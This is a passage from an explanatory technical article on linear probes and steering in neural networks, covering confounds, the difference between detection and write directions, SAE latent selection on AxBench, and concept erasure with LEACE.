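On BigCodeBench, the direction from one-edit bugs was 83.3% accurate at separating new solutions from their edited versions, but it did worse than guessing on the original task. Choosing the layer on the benchmark's own programs helped, but accuracy on the original task rose only to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Rewriting the buggy programs in other styles made almost no difference.

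Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognising a damaged copy of a program is a different task from judging independent attempts. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that part of the more successful direction's 56.7% came from differences in authorship. If the correct candidate was usually the benchmark's solution and the others came from a model, the model's style would help to identify the incorrect candidates in the original task but not in the one-edit pairs. In that case, the low score would be the better measure of how well these models represent correctness. A test on correct and incorrect programs written by the same model would help to decide between the two explanations.

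### Remedies and their limits

Matched pairs rule out any confound that is the same in both members of a pair. But they narrow the concept to the kind of difference the researcher knows how to create, such as a bug introduced by a single edit. And if the editing process leaves a trace, that trace becomes a new confound in every pair.

Balanced designs vary the nuisance independently of the concept. They suit nuisances that are easy to label, like length. But ten yes/no nuisances give 1,024 combinations, and each needs examples with and without the concept. Some combinations are also unnatural. A model playing a flat-earther rarely generates the answer that the Earth is round, so von Klinski and colleagues had to insert it. Balance over the whole dataset also doesn't guarantee balance near the decision boundary, where a max-margin probe is most sensitive.

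Hard negatives for "horse" would be images of pastures without horses. They can be found by collecting a probe's false positives, which are then added to the training data with the correct label. This fails if every pasture in the available data has a horse, because there are no such examples to collect. The training method also matters. If 99 of 100 horse images show a pasture, the one exception barely changes the difference of means, but a logistic probe can adjust to it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that ordinary probes kept getting more accurate with more data, while the difference of means did not.

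Testing under several distribution shifts exposes confounds that change from one dataset to the next, as it did for the SAE probes on harmful requests. The shifts have to vary the suspected confound. Three datasets that cover different subjects but share a template provide only one test of whether the probe depends on the template. The worst score is worth checking along with the average, because several good scores can hide one reversed correlation.

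Projecting out a known nuisance takes a direction $n$ for the nuisance, of length one, and subtracts it from the probe's direction $v$:

$$v' = v - (n \cdot v)\,n$$

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this for "car" with the direction they had learned from false positives, and pictures generated to match the new direction showed much less road and vegetation. The result depends on how much of the concept is mixed into $n$. Let the first coordinate again be the concept and the second the nuisance, and suppose that $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. With the exact nuisance direction $(0, 1)$, subtraction leaves $(0.8, 0)$, which points exactly along the concept. But an estimate of $n$ from the same correlated data might be $(0.6, 0.8)$, and subtraction would then leave about $(0.22, -0.17)$. The nuisance is as large relative to the concept as before, but with the opposite sign. It is safer to estimate $n$ from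 examples in which the concept is constant.

None of these methods removes a confound that nobody has thought of, so researchers also have to check what the probe responds to. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mapped which parts of an image contributed to a probe's score and found that their probe for "building" often relied on an upper corner of the picture. They suspect it was responding to sky, which suggests that a photograph was taken outdoors. For text, researchers can read the highest-scoring examples and the most confident mistakes, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, but they may still not recognise what those examples have in common.

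## Does a direction that detects a concept also control it?

Even if a probe detects exactly the right concept, adding its direction to the activations can be a poor way to steer the model. Activations also contain other information, and a good detector's direction cancels that information out.

Two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose that every activation is

$$x = c\,(1,0) + n\,(1,1)$$

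where $c$ is $+1$ if the concept is present and $-1$ if it is absent, and $n$ is independent noise with a standard normal distribution. The write direction, along which the concept changes the activation, is $(1,0)$. The difference of means points the same way, because the noise averages out. Scoring activations along $(1,0)$ gives $c + n$, which has the correct sign about 84% of the time.

The direction $(1,-1)$ gives a score of $(c+n) - n = c$, so it classifies every example correctly. But $(1,-1)$ equals $2(1,0) - (1,1)$, so adding it to an activation raises $c$ by 2 and also lowers $n$ by 1. The best direction for detecting the concept is therefore different from the direction that changes only that concept. The noise for one concept is often another concept. If $n$ were the formality of a text, steering with $(1,-1)$ would also make the text less formal.

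A single vector can still detect and control a concept fairly well. The direction $(1, -0.5)$ classifies about 98% of examples correctly, and adding it raises $c$ by 1.5 and lowers $n$ by only 0.5.

### Filters and patterns

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) worked out how the read direction, which they call a filter, generally relates to the write direction, which they call a pattern, in brain recordings. In one of their examples, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both channels equally large weights. A surgeon who used large weights to locate the source of the brain signal could therefore cut in the wrong place.

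Let $a$ be the write direction, $w$ the best linear read direction, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. Then, apart from scale,

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} a \qquad\text{and}\qquad a = \Sigma w$$

In the two-dimensional example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between the corresponding entry of the activation and the probe's score. Anyone with a trained probe can therefore estimate a write direction by running the probe on a dataset and computing these covariances. The write direction points the same way as $w$ if the entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variance. That is far from true in many language models, where massive activations can concentrate most of the variance in one direction.

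The conversion does not remove correlated features. Suppose $n$ averages 0.5 when the concept is present and $-0.5$ when it is absent. The difference of means is then $(3,1)$, and adding half of it raises $c$ by 1 and $n$ by 0.5. Multiplying the perfect detector $(1,-1)$ by the new covariance matrix also gives a vector along $(3,1)$. The detector still works perfectly, so the correlation affects only steering here.

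### Concept vectors in image classifiers

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to concept activation vectors, the usual name for concept directions in research on image classifiers. Researchers usually take these vectors from the weights of a linear classifier, but Pahde and colleagues used the covariance between the activations and the concept label. For yes/no labels, this equals the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, apart from scale, so their "pattern-based" method is a familiar one with a new justification.

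They tested it on concepts they controlled. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated pictures of birds in which a single body part determines the class. To get the true direction for each image, they subtracted its activation without the concept from its activation with the concept. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, the difference of means had a higher average cosine similarity with these true directions than the weights of a support vector machine (a max-margin classifier). The classifier was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

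The similarity result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average of the true directions is itself a difference of means. A more useful test is whether the better-aligned vector helps with a practical task.

One such task is measuring how a concept affects a network's output. A common test takes the dot product of the output's gradient and the concept vector, which gives the slope of the output along that vector. Suppose the rest of the network in the two-dimensional example outputs only the second entry of $x$, which is $n$. The concept has no effect on this output, so the slope along $(1,0)$ is correctly zero. But the slope along the perfect detector, $(1,-1)$, is $-1$, which would wrongly suggest that the concept lowers the output. On the bird pictures, where the network has to use the class-defining part, the difference of means gave the maximum sensitivity score on all three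 networks tested. The classifiers' weights did so only on ResNet18.

Another task is making a network stop using a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma, penalizing the squared slope of the output along the timestamp vector. The table gives accuracy on test images that all have a timestamp.

| Network | Uncorrected | Logistic regression vector | Difference of means |
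|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The improvement is large on VGG16, where accuracy on images without timestamps fell only from 0.82 to 0.80, but much smaller on the other networks. The choice of vector made little difference to accuracy when the skin photographs contained real band-aids instead of planted timestamps. Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier's weights for tasks that depend on separating the two groups.

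### Learning both directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder learns a read direction (in its encoder) and a write direction (in its decoder) for each latent. But training optimizes both to reconstruct the activations, including parts that may not interest anyone.

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) look for such pairs in vision networks without reconstructing anything. They first cluster the activations of image patches by direction, which produces a set of linear detectors, each with its own threshold. A sparsity objective encourages only a few detectors to respond to any one patch. They then use each detector and the activations to estimate its write direction, extending an earlier single-concept estimator to many concepts at once.

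The training objective also uses the network's own predictions to guide the search. It encourages the concept detectors to be uncertain only at activations where the network is uncertain about its answer. This favours concepts that affect the output over ones that are merely present.

On artificial data with known pairs, the method recovered the true read and write directions, which shows that it can work when its assumptions hold. On real networks, its detectors often scored substantially better on interpretability measures than those of other unsupervised methods. Real networks have no known pairs to compare with, so the evidence for the write directions there is indirect. It comes from a test based on activation maximisation, which searches for inputs that strongly activate part of a network.

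### Detection and steering in the same benchmark

AxBench, the benchmark of 500 concepts on Gemma 2 models, also measures steering. For each concept, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten ordinary user instructions while adding the concept's direction to its activations. A language model then gave each response three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

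Two responses that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) collected in *Steering LLMs?* show how the scoring works. They steered Gemma with a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. This response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for 1.5 overall. When they steered with a latent for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. That response scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

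The table gives the average steering scores. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE latent with the concept's name, counting a tie as half a win.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 81.8% |
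| Difference of means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent chosen by name | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE latent with the best training AUROC | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| PCA | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The difference of means and the linear probe detected these concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high on steering. We would expect this if the probe's direction is tilted to cancel other features. Multiplying each probe's direction by the covariance matrix and steering with the result could test this.

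For SAE latents too, better detection does not imply better steering. Choosing a latent using labeled examples instead of its name made detection much better but steering slightly worse.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector $w$ for both jobs. It scores each token's activation $h_i$ by $\max(0, w \cdot h_i)$, as a detector would. During training, it takes the average $m$ of the $k$ highest scores in the text and changes every activation to

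$$h_i' = h_i + m\,w$$

It then adjusts $w$ so that the model, with its activations changed this way, assigns high probability to responses that contain the concept. A penalty on the remaining scores encourages $w$ to respond to only a few tokens. The resulting vector detected concepts about as well as the difference of means and steered the model far better.

However, training a vector for its effect on the output isn't enough to make it steer well. Another method in the benchmark also trained a vector to make responses with the concept more probable, in this case by adding it to every activation, without a detection score. Its steering score was 0.026, the lowest of all the methods.

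For every method, stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well. Prompting improved much more with model size, its score rising from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while ReFT-r1 didn't improve consistently.

### Choosing latents by their effect

The low SAE scores may partly reflect how people choose latents. Automatically generated names describe the texts that activate a latent, but steering depends on how the latent affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two properties separately. To find the 20 tokens that each latent promotes most, they multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into predictions. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplified the latent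 while the model read the neutral text "In my experience," and measured how much more probable the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens became, adjusting for its rank.

Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent activated strongly on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent promoted words for hair and had an output score of 0.81 but an input score of zero. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

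On AxBench, steering with only the SAE latents that had an output score of at least 0.1 scored 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Both scores are higher than the earlier results for the difference of means at the same layers (0.322 and 0.158). Compared with ReFT-r1, the filtered latents scored lower at the first layer (0.546 against 0.630) and higher at the second (0.470 against 0.401).

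But two features of the comparison favour the SAEs. Before any filtering, Arad and colleagues' SAE scores were 0.293 and 0.387, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. At the later layer, about three quarters of the total improvement came from this difference in set-up. The filter also removes concepts from the test instead of finding better latents for them, while the other methods' scores are averages over all 500 concepts. Scoring every method on only the retained concepts would be fairer.

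Later tests of the output-score filter are less favourable. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model to pick out steerable latents from descriptions of both what activates them and how they change the output. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this method's steering score, averaged over different shares of concepts kept, was 23.2% higher than with no filter and 30.5% higher than with the output-score filter. The output-score filter therefore did about 6% worse than no filter. A 23.2% improvement raises the unfiltered score of 0.140 to about 0.17, close to the 0.178 that the difference of means achieved at that layer without discarding any concepts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used a different selection method, which also improved SAE steering on three models, with the smallest relative gain on the largest model.

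Jørgensen and Hansen instead gave the latents new names. They ran SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They computed the share of each post's tokens on which a latent was active, and matched latents to the tags that this share predicted best. They kept the 50 best matches per forum, after excluding rare tags and latents with very low output scores. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though below prompting. Dropping the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from the better names.

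This is good evidence that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a suitable latent for a concept someone already has in mind, because the 50 best matches are concepts that fit the SAE. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts' simpler names, and the method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B. Later work has greatly raised the scores of selected SAE latents, but prompting still scores highest.

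### Information a model has and information it uses

A probe can decode a concept perfectly from a model's activations even if the concept has no effect on what the model does. In the two-dimensional example, if the network outputs only $n$, then $c$ has no effect on the output, although a probe can read $c$ without error.

Detection and control can also change separately during training. Wang and colleagues found this in two Pythia models by comparing probe accuracy with their gradient measure, which is high when small changes along the probe's directions affect the model's predictions unusually strongly.

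Probe accuracy usually rose during training and then levelled off, but the gradient measure behaved differently. For parts of speech, for example, it peaked early and then declined while the concept remained easy to decode. The measure's first clear peak came before probe accuracy improved fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The models' predictions therefore seem most sensitive to a concept's directions around the time the models learn the concept, or earlier.

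These measurements are harder to interpret because they use the probes' read directions. As in the example of the network that outputs only $n$, changes along a read direction can affect the loss even if the concept does not. The same measure works for any set of directions, so repeating it with differences of means would help to show how much the use of read directions affects the results.

### Removing a concept

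Another way to test whether a model uses a concept is to delete the concept and see what changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method, called amnesic probing, in 2021. It usually relies on null-space projection, which repeatedly deletes probe directions.

Deleting the read direction doesn't necessarily delete the concept. Projecting $(1,-1)$ out of the example's activations leaves

$$x' = \left(n + \tfrac{c}{2}\right)(1,1)$$

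and a new probe can still recover $c$ from this 69% of the time. A second projection, along $(1,1)$, removes the rest of the concept but also removes $n$. In two dimensions, nothing is left. With thousands of dimensions the damage is smaller, but each round can still delete other features that the model needs.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by using both directions. For a yes/no concept, it computes

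$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \bar x)}{w \cdot a}\,a$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation, $a$ is the difference of means and $w = \Sigma^{-1}a$. It measures the concept along the read direction and subtracts it along the write direction. In the example, this removes $c(1,0)$ and leaves $n(1,1)$ exactly as it was. After LEACE, the two groups have the same mean, and no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the activations. Of all the linear ways to achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least on average. Simply projecting out the difference of means also makes the group means equal, but in the example it changes the activations twice as much, measured by the average squared distance.

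Even this precise removal can change behaviour for the wrong reason. Suppose again that $n$ averages 0.5 with the concept and $-0.5$ without it, so that $n = 0.5c + m$, where $m$ is unrelated to $c$. Then

$$x = c\,(1.5, 0.5) + m\,(1,1)$$

and LEACE leaves $m(1,1)$. It has removed the part of $n$ that was correlated with the concept. A network that outputs only $n$ now gives different answers, although it never used $c$. Any method that removes all linear information about $c$ has this problem, because an unchanged $n$ would still help to predict $c$. Kumar and colleagues' experiments with null-space projection found such damage in real classifiers.

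A common control is to remove the same number of random directions, which shows how much damage comes from deleting any directions at all. This control can't rule out that the damage came from removing a feature correlated with the concept, because random directions are unlikely to include that feature. A better control is to compute the concept's directions from inputs where the concept and the suspected feature vary independently, then remove those directions on the same inputs.

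If removing a concept from the activations doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still use the concept. LEACE removes only information that a linear classifier can use, but the rest of the network is nonlinear, so it may still use what remains. The model may also get the concept from other tokens or compute it again in a later layer.

### Steering and normal use

Successful steering doesn't prove that a model normally uses a direction either. Suppose that a later part of the network computes $\max(0, c - 3)$. With ordinary inputs, $c is never more than 1, so this part always outputs zero. Adding $(5, 0)$ to the activation raises $c$ to 4 or 6 and makes its output positive. The network's output then changes through a mechanism that ordinary inputs never activate. This possibility is hard to dismiss because steering experiments often use strong interventions and choose the strength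 that works best. The steering vector can also contain correlated features, which may cause the change instead.

A better test keeps the activation within its usual range. A researcher can read the concept's strength in one input and replace it with the strength from another:

$$x' = x + \frac{w \cdot (x_{\text{other}} - x)}{w \cdot a}\,a$$

In the original example, this swap changes $c$ from $-1$ to $+1$ and leaves $n$ unchanged. If the network then behaves as it does on natural inputs with the same $n$ and the concept present, it probably uses the concept in its ordinary processing. The test is convincing only if $a$ comes from data in which the concept varies independently of other features. If the difference of means is $(3,1)$, as in the correlated example, the swap also changes $n$, and the network could be responding to the change in $n$ instead.
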